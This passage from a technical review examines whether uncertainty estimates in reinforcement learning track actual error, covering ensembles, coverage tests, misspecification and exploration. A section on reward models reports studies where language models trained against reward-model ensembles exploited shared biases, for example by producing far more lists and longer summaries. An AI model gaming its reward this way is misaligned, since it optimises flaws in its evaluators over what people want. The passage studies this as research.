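The Fourier prior with the shorter length scale detected unfamiliar points best but predicted the size of the error less well than the resampled ensemble, partly because of the training procedure. For the methods with prior functions, one network learned the mean prediction, and another learned to cancel the prior function at the training inputs without using the labels. The stated uncertainty therefore depends only on where the inputs lie. If the labels followed a much steeper curve, the errors in the gap would grow but the uncertainty would stay the same. The members of the resampled ensemble fit the labels, so their predictions can differ more where the labels are noisy or change quickly.

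A short length scale probably contributes too. Under the Gaussian process that the Fourier prior imitates, with ℓ = 0.25, a single training point at distance 0.1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.38. At distance 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. The uncertainty rises steeply at the edge of the data and is almost flat beyond it. This helps detect hidden points but gives little indication of which ones have the largest errors. On the power dataset, the Fourier prior reached an AUROC of 0.907 with a correlation of only 0.015.

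About four fifths of the ensemble's average advantage in predicting error comes from two of the eight datasets, energy and yacht. Its correlations there were 0.49 and 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.15 for the Fourier prior. Across the other six datasets, the ensemble averages 0.23 and the Fourier prior 0.20. The errors are also approximate, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues didn't know the true functions behind the real datasets and instead measured errors against another network trained on all the data, including the hidden third.

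The true function was known in a synthetic task with three clusters of training points. There the Fourier prior with ℓ = 0.5 beat the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.931 and a correlation of 0.68 against 0.41. But the true functions were drawn from a Gaussian process of the same family as the prior, so the result shows what a nearly correct prior can achieve, and designers of agents can rarely count on having one.

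The Fourier prior has a variance of 1 whatever the units of the labels, so its standard deviations would need rescaling before use as error bars, and this can't be seen from either score.

### A benchmark with a known source of data

*The Neural Testbed* generates classification problems from random neural networks, so the true class probabilities are known for every test point. Each network has two hidden layers of 50 units and assigns class probabilities to points in a plane. An agent receives between 1 and 1,000 labelled points and predicts the labels of new ones. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is calculated for one label at a time and for ten labels jointly, and a lower score is better.

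Exact Bayesian inference would achieve the best possible average score, because the prior is known, but the calculation is infeasible even here. The benchmark therefore compares each agent's predictions with the truth rather than comparing the agent's variance with the exact posterior variance.

| Agent | Loss for one label | Loss for ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
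| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network has no epistemic uncertainty and treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is about ten times its loss for one label, as expected. The ordinary ensemble and dropout do hardly better, so the disagreement among their predictions carries almost no useful information about how errors at different points are correlated. Adding prior functions reduces the ensemble's joint loss by a quarter, and most of this benefit comes when training data are scarce. Langevin sampling does best but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

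When the researchers generated problems with other activation functions and network widths, the ranking on joint predictions barely changed, but the ranking on single predictions sometimes reversed. A follow-up, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), found the same pattern and reported that joint scores correlated closely with how well the agents made decisions.

Osband and colleagues describe the benchmark as a unit test, which seems about right. A method that fails on two-dimensional inputs and data from a known source is unlikely to work in a harder setting. Passing is only weak evidence that a method will work for critics, though, because the benchmark's labels are fixed and errors can't spread from one target to the next.

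### Value estimates under frozen policies

Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran tests on two tasks, swinging a pole ("cartpole") and making a two-legged robot run ("cheetah"). In both, they froze a partly trained policy and trained only the critics for another two million steps, with three random seeds.

In each task, they chose six configurations, ranging from common ones to some that the policy almost never reaches, such as a cheetah on its back. They set one velocity in each configuration to 20 different values, for a total of 120 test states per task. The reference value for each state was the average return of 16 rollouts of up to 2,500 steps, since later rewards have negligible weight at γ = 0.99. They counted the third of the states in the most densely visited areas as familiar and the third in the least densely visited areas as unfamiliar.

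With standard temporal-difference training in cartpole, the reported uncertainty was nearly the same in every state, whether the policy visited it constantly or never reached it, and the value estimates were slightly too high. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues had the model learn rewards and uncertainty separately, the uncertainty fell in the frequently visited states and stayed high in the others.

The two training losses show why this can happen. Call the three networks described earlier b (for the mean value), c (which cancels the prior function g) and h (which propagates what remains). The prediction is b + c + g + h. Three errors matter for each transition:

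δ_b = r + γb(s′, a′) − b(s, a)

δ_c = c(s, a) + g(s, a)

δ_h = γ(h + c + g)(s′, a′) − h(s, a)

Standard training minimises the average of (δ_b − δ_c + δ_h)², while the separated version minimises the average of δ_b² + δ_c² + δ_h². In the standard loss, the errors can cancel. If δ_b and δ_c are both 1 and δ_h is 0, the loss is zero, even though the mean value is wrong and part of the prior function remains in a state with data. The separated loss is 2, so training continues to correct both errors.

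Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that, for sufficiently flexible networks, a solution of the separated problem also solves the standard one when the target networks are fixed. The near-uniform uncertainty therefore comes from training with finite data and imperfect optimisation, not from the standard loss itself.

The separated version also has a limit that doesn't show up in its scores. At the end of training, the spread at a state is the spread of the discounted sum of what remains of c + g along the policy's future path, and this sum doesn't include rewards. If the agent has visited a state often enough to cancel the prior function there, the stated uncertainty is close to zero even if the rewards are so noisy that their average is still poorly known. Like universal value-function uncertainties, the method measures gaps in the data but not the error from random outcomes.

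The effect of the separation depends on the length scale. In cheetah, it improved both the AUROC and the correlation with error when ℓ was 2.5 or more, but not consistently when ℓ was 0.5 or 1. Standard training strongly overestimated values at those shorter length scales, because a rapidly varying prior function adds more noise to the targets. For their later experiments, Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose a length scale from 1 to 7.5 for each environment, based on how well the agent explored. A designer can't learn from this tuning which length scale gives the most accurate uncertainty.

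These experiments do test value uncertainty, with bootstrapped targets and measured errors, but on a small scale. The 120 states lie along six lines, and neighbouring states on a line have similar values and errors, so they provide far fewer than 120 independent checks. Both versions also predicted values poorly in some rarely visited regions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues caution that their plotted bands of one standard deviation aren't calibrated intervals, and they don't report coverage. The results support using the separated critic to find unfamiliar states in similar tasks, but not treating its standard deviation as the size of a typical error.

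### Removing part of the training data

In the previous experiment, unfamiliar states differed from familiar ones in many ways besides the amount of data. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) isolated the effect of missing data by deleting a chosen region from the training set. Their agent has five critics that predict future costs, such as penalties for extreme observations, instead of rewards, but the mathematics is the same as for values. All five critics learn from the same target, and each trains on a random four-fifths of the examples at every update.

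They first measured how the spread relates to error, without deleting anything. They ran 15 trained policies, five each for a four-legged robot, a one-legged hopper and a navigation task, and recorded 223,607 transitions. The rank correlation between the spread and the absolute error was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.10. When they used the spread to pick out the largest tenth of the errors, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The spread was much better at identifying transitions with extreme observations, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the seven policies that encountered any.

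The reference in this test was a single observed sum of costs from each state, not an average over repeated rollouts, so any randomness in the costs counts as error and lowers the correlation. A standard deviation from only five critics is also imprecise. Both problems could hide a modest relationship, so the near-zero correlation doesn't prove that the spread is unrelated to error.

The deletion experiment avoids some of this difficulty by comparing two sets of critics with the same limitations:

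1. Keep the 15 policies fixed, and divide their episodes into 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Remove the fifth of the data with the largest observations. In a second version, remove the fifth that lies furthest along a random direction in the space of states and actions.
3. Train five new critics on what remains.
4. Train five control critics on the same number of transitions, drawn at random from all the training episodes, with the same initial weights and number of updates.
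5. On the test episodes, check whether the spread identifies the removed region and whether it tracks the error.

With the usual bootstrapped targets, removing the largest observations raised the AUROC for that region from 0.585 in the control to 0.753. Removing data along a random direction raised it from 0.571 to 0.670. The table shows the gains over the control critics, with 95% confidence intervals. In the last two rows, the critics learned from the costs that actually followed each transition, so their targets contained no estimates.

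| Removed region | Training targets | Gain in AUROC | Gain in correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large observations | Bootstrapped | 0.168 (0.118 to 0.218) | 0.003 (−0.066 to 0.064) |
| Random direction | Bootstrapped | 0.099 (0.044 to 0.153) | 0.051 (0.003 to 0.102) |
| Large observations | Observed costs | 0.153 (0.106 to 0.201) | 0.128 (0.040 to 0.243) |
| Random direction | Observed costs | 0.087 (0.022 to 0.148) | 0.030 (−0.054 to 0.114) |

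Missing data clearly increased the spread, but with bootstrapped targets it barely improved how well the spread predicted the error. To test whether noisy targets could have the same effect as missing data, Hou and colleagues added noise to the control critics' targets, as large as the targets' own standard deviation. Deleting a region still produced the better detector, by 0.126 for large observations and 0.110 for the random direction. The result was inconclusive in the navigation task.

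Hou and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the critics is only weakly related to their error because the target they share is biased. The better correlation with observed costs in the third row is consistent with this. As in the self-returning state, disagreement doesn't reveal an error that all the critics learn from their target.

In the earlier example, the error had a standard deviation of 1 in familiar states and 4 in unfamiliar ones, and the correct spreads had a correlation of 0.56 with the absolute error. Adding an independent error with standard deviation 8 to every state, the same for all critics, lowers that correlation to 0.07 and the coverage of the 90% intervals to 35%, although the spread still separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

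This makes the deletion test strong evidence about agents that use a shared bootstrapped target, which is a common design. It is weaker evidence about ensembles with separate targets, lasting resampling or prior functions, none of which Hou and colleagues used. The test also covers the data that trained policies generate, not arbitrary states far from any data.

### Intervals for the value of a policy

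The most direct tests of scale come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. A hospital might want to know how well a new treatment rule would work before trying it on patients, for instance. The usual target is a single number, the average value over the starting states. An interval for it can come from resampling:

1. Estimate the value from the full dataset. Call the result v̂.
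2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and estimate the value again.
3. Repeat this many times, and record how far each new estimate lies from v̂.
4. For a 90% interval, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of these differences, q₅ and q₉₅. The interval runs from v̂ − q₉₅ to v̂ − q₅.

Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals on Frozen Lake, a small grid world where an agent slips on ice on its way to a goal. They generated 200 datasets of each size and counted how often the interval contained the true value. This coverage was close to the stated level with large datasets but far too low with fewer than 50 episodes.

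Rare rewards are one likely reason. Suppose the policy that collects the data reaches the goal in one episode out of ten. A dataset of ten episodes then has a 35% chance of containing no reward at all. Resampling such a dataset produces no spread in the estimates, as with the ensembles described earlier, so the interval is a single point that misses the true value. The interval's coverage therefore can't exceed 65%, whatever its nominal level.

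Kostrikov and Nachum widened the intervals by adding two copies of each transition to the dataset, one with the reward raised and one with it lowered by a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, and resampling from the enlarged dataset. This adds only 4% to the variance of the rewards, but it creates variation in states where the data had none. Coverage in small datasets rose to slightly above the stated level. The method doesn't help when all rewards in a dataset are equal, because their standard deviation is then zero.

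Kostrikov and Nachum prove that coverage converges to the stated level as the data grow, if rewards are bounded and every state and action that the policy uses has at least a fixed probability of appearing in the data. The second condition almost never holds when states or actions are continuous. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, makes the resampling valid again, but for a biased version of the value. In their tests on simulated robots, some intervals computed without this penalty were so inaccurate that they fell outside the plots. Heavy regularisation of a learned model produced intervals that missed the true value in one task. The tests used five seeds per setting, too few to measure coverage precisely.

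Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, found a similar dependence on the amount of data. In Cliff Walking, another grid world, the coverage of their 90% intervals approached 90% as they added episodes, and the intervals were almost as narrow as those calculated from the true distribution of errors. Ten episodes were too few, and they recommend more than 50. For values that are linear in known features, they prove that the coverage converges to the correct level as the amount of data grows, provided that applying a Bellman update to any function linear in those features gives another such function. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), which builds intervals from learned models of the environment, also notes that resampling has no guarantee for finite data.

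Hao and colleagues resample whole episodes because transitions within an episode depend on each other. When they resampled single transitions in Cliff Walking, the distribution of errors was irregular and wrong. Bootstrapped DQN selects single transitions for each critic, so the positive results for whole episodes may not apply to it. Kostrikov and Nachum note that many agents train every critic on the full dataset, without resampling or the correction in step 4. In their initial experiments, this simpler approach gave poor intervals for off-policy evaluation, although they don't report figures.

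These studies measure coverage over repeated datasets from the same environment. This coverage is more useful to someone with a single environment than the Bayesian guarantee, which holds only on average over a prior. But the studies check one value per policy, while an agent relies on the uncertainty at thousands of states and actions. They also retrain the estimator many times (100 in Cliff Walking), whereas agents usually have five to twenty critics.

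Coverage of returns can't replace coverage of values as a test. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) reports roughly correct coverage for the returns of a policy at the 75%, 90% and 95% levels, as long as the model had not begun to overfit. But an interval for returns can pass this test even if it leaves out all uncertainty about the value. In the example with seven successes in ten tries, the posterior variance was 0.017 out of a total of 0.222. If the outcomes were normally distributed with these variances, a 90% interval that ignored the 0.017 would still contain 89% of them.

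*A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) comes closer to testing values in individual situations. Its model predicts the average outcome of a treatment policy given a patient's history, and the paper checks how often the model's intervals contain the true average in simulated data. Coverage deviated most from the stated level in tasks where few of the recorded histories followed the policy, and such tasks were more common over longer horizons. Coverage was too low in some tasks and too high in others, so widening every interval would correct some tasks and make others worse.

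## When does the variance shrink while the error remains?

More data reduce the part of an agent's error that comes from chance in the sample. Error that comes from the model, the selection of estimates or the reward remains while the variance keeps falling, so the agent becomes confidently wrong. Two causes were discussed earlier: a Gaussian process variance that does not depend on the rewards, and errors in critics that come from bootstrapped targets. The causes below have different remedies, and some cannot be detected from the agent's own estimates.

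### The closest available model

*Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (2026) proves that Bayesian value functions converge to the true value function if the model is correctly specified and only one setting of its parameters matches the truth. If the model is misspecified, a theorem by Fellows and colleagues shows that the posterior concentrates on the available model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, even if that model is badly wrong.

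For example, suppose two states look identical to an agent. The return is always 0 from one and always 10 from the other, and the agent visits them equally often. It treats them as a single state with normally distributed returns. The closest model of this kind has the mean m that minimises the average squared distance to the returns:

½(0 − m)² + ½(10 − m)² = 25 + (m − 5)²

The minimum is at m = 5, and the agent treats the remaining 25 as noise with a standard deviation of 5. After 10,000 visits, its estimate is 5 with a posterior standard deviation of 5/√10,000 = 0.05. The true value is 0 or 10, so the error is 5, which is 100 posterior standard deviations. After a million visits, the posterior standard deviation has fallen to 0.005, but the error is still 5, which is now 1,000 posterior standard deviations.

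Bayes' rule has worked as intended here. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes the posterior as the distribution that best balances closeness to the prior against fit to the data, measured by the log probability the model gives to the data. By this standard, 5 is the best single number. The 0.05 correctly describes how well the agent knows the average return across both states, but the agent needs the value of the state it is in.

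The agent can't detect the mistake from the returns alone, because a single state where a coin toss decides between 0 and 10 would produce the same returns, and its value really would be 5. The difference between 0 and 10 is therefore aleatoric only for an agent that can't tell the states apart. For example, if the corridor the agent came through determines the state, an agent that can remember the corridor can learn both values exactly. Giving the agent the missing information is the best remedy, but the designer has to know what that information is.

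Another remedy is to add a margin that doesn't shrink with more data. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) evaluates each model by the worst case among all distributions within a Kullback–Leibler distance ε of it. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest mean within this distance is m − σ√(2ε). In the example, this lowest mean falls to the worse state's value of 0 when ε = 0.5. But if the agent were in the worse state on only one visit in 100, ε would have to be about 50, which would make the agent far too pessimistic on the other 99.

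The designer has to choose ε, because it stands for what the model leaves out. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) adds a term for misspecification to the agent's uncertainty bonus, but its algorithms must also be given the amount of misspecification. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines that amount as the smallest average divergence between the true environment and any available model, which an agent can't calculate without knowing the true environment.

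### Selecting the highest estimate

Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of several tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 1.54. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it is general. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If the action with the highest estimate is chosen, its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best action, and its true value is at most as high. So its overestimate is at least as large as the best action's, which averages zero because each estimate is unbiased.

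The stated uncertainty doesn't account for choosing the action with the highest estimate. Even if each action's 90% interval is correct on its own, the chosen action's interval contains the true value only 60% of the time, because it misses whenever any of the ten estimates is more than 1.645 standard deviations too high.

The bias depends on how many actions the agent compares and how close they are in value. With two equally good actions it is 0.56, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. If one of the two is better by 2, the bias falls to 0.21, since the agent usually picks that one. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the bias decreases as the alternatives differ more in value, although the original article's figures for unequal alternatives were wrong. Errors shared by all the actions also reduce the bias, because they don't affect the ranking.

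*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the decision itself need not be bad. In the ten-action example, no other choice would have been better. The harm comes from taking the estimate at face value, which happens when a critic's highest estimate becomes part of the next training target.

In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the agent starts with a prior for the actions' values, calculates the posterior means, and picks the action with the highest one. If the prior and the model are correct, this mean is the chosen action's expected value given all the data, including the data that led the agent to choose it, so the agent doesn't need to correct it further.

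Suppose the true values of ten actions come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in their estimates have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but the action it belongs to is worth only 1.09 on average. An agent with the correct prior halves every estimate, so it correctly expects 1.09. If the prior's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the agent multiplies the estimates by 0.9 and expects 1.96, which removes only a fifth of the bias.

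The reply is therefore correct, but it requires distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where they are supposed to come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) correct the results of online experiments in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and they warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. Hierarchical models can estimate the prior from the alternatives. If ten independent estimates vary no more than expected from their known errors, the true values are probably close together, and the agent should move all the estimates towards their average.

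This works for separate experiments with known errors, but a critic's value estimates all come from the same network, and the agent has to estimate how large their errors are. There is also little reason to expect the network's prior over values to be correct, since designers rarely choose it deliberately. Continuous actions add to the problem because the agent searches over far more than ten candidates.

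In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) argues that policy updates selectively exploit small errors in the critic. Özalp bounds the resulting overestimate by a quantity proportional to the largest variance among the next actions, and removes it by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the target. This variance is the randomness of the one-step target, not the posterior variance. Özalp does not penalize epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that an agent should explore actions it knows little about and that such a penalty would discourage this.

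An agent can also select actions with one set of critics and evaluate them with another. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics to rank candidate actions and a separate one to value the chosen action. If the evaluating critic's errors are independent of the others', its estimate has no selection bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the bias remains, which is 0.77 in the ten-action example.

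### Errors that all the critics share

Ensemble spread can't detect an error that all the critics make. Let each critic's error be c + uₖ, where c is the same for all of them and the uₖ are independent. The critics' disagreement depends only on the uₖ. The average of J critics has an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Suppose c has a standard deviation of 3 and each uₖ has a standard deviation of 1. Five critics then typically have a spread of about 1, while the typical error of their average is 3.03. With a hundred critics, the spread is still about 1 and the typical error of the average is 3.00.

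Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the predictions alone can detect an error that all the critics share. Suppose three critics predict 9, 10 and 11. The true value could be 10, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it could be 4, with errors of 5, 6 and 7. Only outside evidence or a further assumption can distinguish the two cases.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement "cannot represent a fluctuation shared by both selector critics". They therefore add a floor, ε, to the uncertainty, which they fix beforehand and check on separate data. In their model, if the two critics' predictions differ by d, the variance is d²/4 + ε², so the standard deviation is still ε when the critics agree exactly. The floor of 0.05 passed all of their checks on simulated noise, including noise common to both critics.

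However, the floor covers only random fluctuations of the critics' scores around their own mean, so a lasting bias common to both critics can be much larger than the floor. The floor is also the same for every action, so it doesn't indicate where the shared error is large. Agents with the full method had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of algorithm and task. This is evidence that the method improves learning, but it doesn't test whether the stated uncertainty matches the error.

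### How much error do ensembles share?

The best evidence comes from reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to score a language model's outputs, and from language models that act as judges. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models to maximise the average score of five reward models. Each reward model had been pretrained on general text with a different random seed, but all five still rewarded some of the same irrelevant features. In the human preference data for a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the language model's answers were lists. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length.

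Shared training data are a likely cause. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied four reward models trained on one dataset and found imbalances in the data that the models could learn as rules of thumb.

Researchers often summarise shared error as an effective number of independent evaluators. If J evaluators have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, this number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

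The effective number of independent evaluators can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, however many evaluators there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, all measured this number for language models.

| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
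|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. This matters for an agent that relies on agreement, because Kohli found that unanimous verdicts from nine judges were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the judges had been independent and equally accurate.

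For evaluators that give numerical scores, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. This may be too low, because they used another learned model as the reference for measuring errors, and any noise in that reference looks like an error common to all the evaluators. They show that the noise averages out if they multiply the error relative to one reference by the error relative to a second, independent reference. The same method should work for critics, with two separate batches of rollouts as the references.

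These correlations don't necessarily make the spread too small on average. In a large ensemble whose members' errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the spread is σ√(1 − ρ) and the typical error of the average is σ√ρ. The error exceeds the spread only if ρ is above 0.5, and three of the four measured correlations are below this. But at ρ = 0.9, the error is three times the spread. Critics that learn from the same data and a shared target may well have correlations close to 0.9, but none of these studies measured critics.

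Models that disagree can also share a large error, because disagreement doesn't measure the error they have in common. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data disagreed substantially about the same answers, but they could still have had such an error.

Making the ensemble members more diverse helps somewhat. With the largest reward models in the summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues found that another model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when they used a single reward model, 87.3% when they used an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and that adding five weaker open-weight models raised this effective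 number to 3.8. Adding a second training seed for one model raised it by only 0.11.

Some agents use the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, this protects against overestimation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate. It fails when all the members make the same mistake.

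### Changes in the environment or the policy

Old data can become misleading when the environment changes. Suppose an agent has observed 1,000 returns from a state whose true value is 10. The returns have a noise standard deviation of 5, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.16. Then a motor wears out and the true value drops to 4. After 100 more returns, the agent's estimate is the overall average, 9.45, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.15. The agent is slightly more certain than before, but its estimate is wrong by 36 posterior standard deviations.

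If the agent used only the last 100 returns, its estimate would be close to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. But the standard deviation would also be 0.5 if nothing had changed, more than three times what it would be with the full data. Geist and Pietquin make a similar compromise when they add drift to their Kalman filter. In both cases, the designer has to guess how quickly the environment changes.

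The agent itself can cause the change. Fellows and colleagues assume that the states in the data come from a fixed distribution, or from a process that settles into one. As an agent improves its policy, it changes which states it visits, so their theorem doesn't directly apply while it learns. Under misspecification, the change in states also changes which model is closest. If a new policy leads the agent to the better of the two identical-looking states nine times out of ten, the average return there becomes 9, but the agent's estimate from the old data is still 5, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

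A state's value can also change because the agent's policy changes. If the old policy chose with equal probability between an action worth 0 and one worth 10, the state's value was 5, but it is 10 under a policy that always chooses the better action. The old data are still useful here because they show what each action is worth. Off-policy methods use them to recalculate the state's value under the new policy, but this works only for states and actions that the data cover.

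The spread of the estimates should increase where the data don't cover the new policy, and to some extent it does. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of summaries differed more as training moved the language model away from its original outputs. Yet the models all still rewarded the unwanted features. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect dropout and epistemic neural networks to have the same weakness, because their uncertainty estimates don't necessarily grow with distance from the data. They recommend methods that represent this distance explicitly.

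### The wrong reward

The posterior variance of a value describes uncertainty about future reward as the designer defined it. Suppose an online shop rewards an agent for clicks, and the agent estimates that a recommendation is worth 3.00 discounted clicks, with a standard deviation of 0.01. This estimate may be accurate even if most customers regret what they buy. The data record clicks but not regret, so more data can reduce only the uncertainty about clicks.

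No calibration test would reveal a misspecified reward, because the Monte Carlo values used as the reference are computed from that same reward. A critic can therefore have exactly the right coverage while its agent is optimized for something nobody wants.

An agent that learns its reward from people can be uncertain about that reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes reward models that output a probability distribution instead of a single score, so that a language model in training receives less reward where the reward is uncertain. This should help when there are too few human judgements to determine the reward.

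More ratings don't remove an error that the raters share. Suppose raters consistently give long answers one point more than they deserve. With more ratings, the reward model becomes more certain of the extra point, just as the agent with two identical-looking states became more certain of its estimate of 5. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found correlations between reward models' scores and how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The paper suggests that reward models may have learned to favour styles that were common in their training data over quality. To detect such a bias, someone has to compare the scores with a separate judgement of what people want, which neither the agent's data nor its variance provides.

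## Does acting on the variance improve exploration?

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover a better one. Random actions let it explore, but they are very unlikely to lead to a reward that requires a long series of correct moves. Many researchers therefore use the posterior variance, or a stand-in such as ensemble spread, to steer the agent towards actions whose values are uncertain. This often works better than random exploration. However, good exploration is weak evidence that the variance measures accuracy. In several experiments, agents explored better after a change that moved their uncertainty estimates away from the posterior standard deviation.

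### Three rules for choosing actions

Optimism adds a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to each estimate. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

Q̄(s, a) + λσ(s, a)

where Q̄ is the posterior mean, σ is the posterior standard deviation and λ is a constant that the designer sets. An action can win because its estimate is high or because the agent is unsure about it. If it turns out to be poor, trying it lowers both terms, and the agent moves on.

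Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no such constant. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment from its belief, works out the best policy for that environment and follows it until the episode ends. It therefore chooses each policy with the probability it assigns to that policy being the best. To save computation, the agent can draw a value function instead of an environment.

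The value of perfect information comes from Bayesian Q-learning, a method that Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced in 1998. It is the expected gain from learning an action's true value, and the gain is positive only if the agent would then choose differently. Let m₁ be the highest posterior mean among the actions and m₂ the second highest. If the agent learned that the true value of action a was x, it would gain

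- m₂ − x, if a is the action that currently looks best and x is below m₂
- x − m₁, if a is any other action and x is above m₁
- nothing in all other cases

Averaging over the agent's belief about x gives

VPI(a) = ∫ Gain(x) p(x | D) dx

The agent takes the action with the highest Q̄(s, a) + VPI(a). If the belief about a is normal with standard deviation σ, then VPI(a) = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. To get z, divide the distance between the action's mean and a comparison mean by σ. The comparison mean is m₂ for the action with the highest mean and m₁ for the others.

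The table applies the three rules to three actions with independent normal beliefs, using λ = 1 for optimism.

| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic value | Chance under posterior sampling | VPI | Mean + VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 62% | 0.08 | 10.08 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 12 | 38% | 0.76 | 9.76 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | below 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

With optimism, the agent chooses B, while with the value of perfect information (VPI) it still chooses A. If B's standard deviation were 4, its VPI would be 1.15 and the agent would choose B under both rules. The agent is as unsure about C as about B, but learning C's value is worth almost nothing, because C would have to be more than three standard deviations better than expected to change the agent's choice.

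The formula assumes that the agent learns the true value exactly, so it overstates the benefit of a single noisy try. It also counts the gain from only one choice, although the agent may use the information many times.

### Correct variances are not enough for posterior sampling

Suppose an agent knows that it must choose correctly in ten states in a row to reach an unfamiliar place, and that a wrong choice ends the episode with no reward. Its belief about the value x of that place is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent evaluates a policy that chooses at random, the value of the correct action is x in the tenth state, x/2 in the ninth, x/4 in the eighth, and so on.

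An agent that draws x once per episode makes all ten correct choices whenever x is positive, which is half the time. If the agent instead draws each action's value separately, with the same variances, the correct action's value has an even chance of exceeding zero in each state. The agent then makes all ten correct choices in only one episode out of 1,024, which is no better than choosing at random.

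Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) prove in *Successor Uncertainties* that the problem is general. They assume that the draws for different states and actions are independent, and that in each state the beliefs about all actions are symmetric around the same value, which is typical before the agent has found any reward. By symmetry, an action is as likely to have the highest draw as the lowest. It can't have both, so its probability of having the highest is at most one half. Since the draws in different states are independent, the probability of any given sequence of L actions is at most 2⁻ᴸ, whatever the variances are.

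The result applies to the exploration method that O'Donoghue and colleagues built on the uncertainty Bellman equation, because their agent adds separate random noise to each action's value at every step. Janz and colleagues tested that agent on a task similar to the ten-state example, where the correct action differs from state to state and the only reward comes at the end. It did no better than random exploration. An ensemble with prior functions solved large versions of the task, but it needed about 25 times as much computation as the method Janz and colleagues proposed.

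Their method, Successor Uncertainties, keeps the dependence between states by placing the belief on rewards:

1. The agent learns features φ(s, a) such that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, φ(s, a)ᵀw.
2. It learns ψ(s, a), the discounted sum of the features it expects to encounter after taking action a in state s.
3. It fits the weights w to the observed rewards by Bayesian linear regression, which gives a normal belief with covariance Σ.
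4. It draws w and uses ψ(s, a)ᵀw as the value of every state and action.

If two actions lead to the same uncertain reward, their values rise and fall together across draws. The covariance between the values of (s, a) and (s′, a′) is ψ(s, a)ᵀΣψ(s′, a′).

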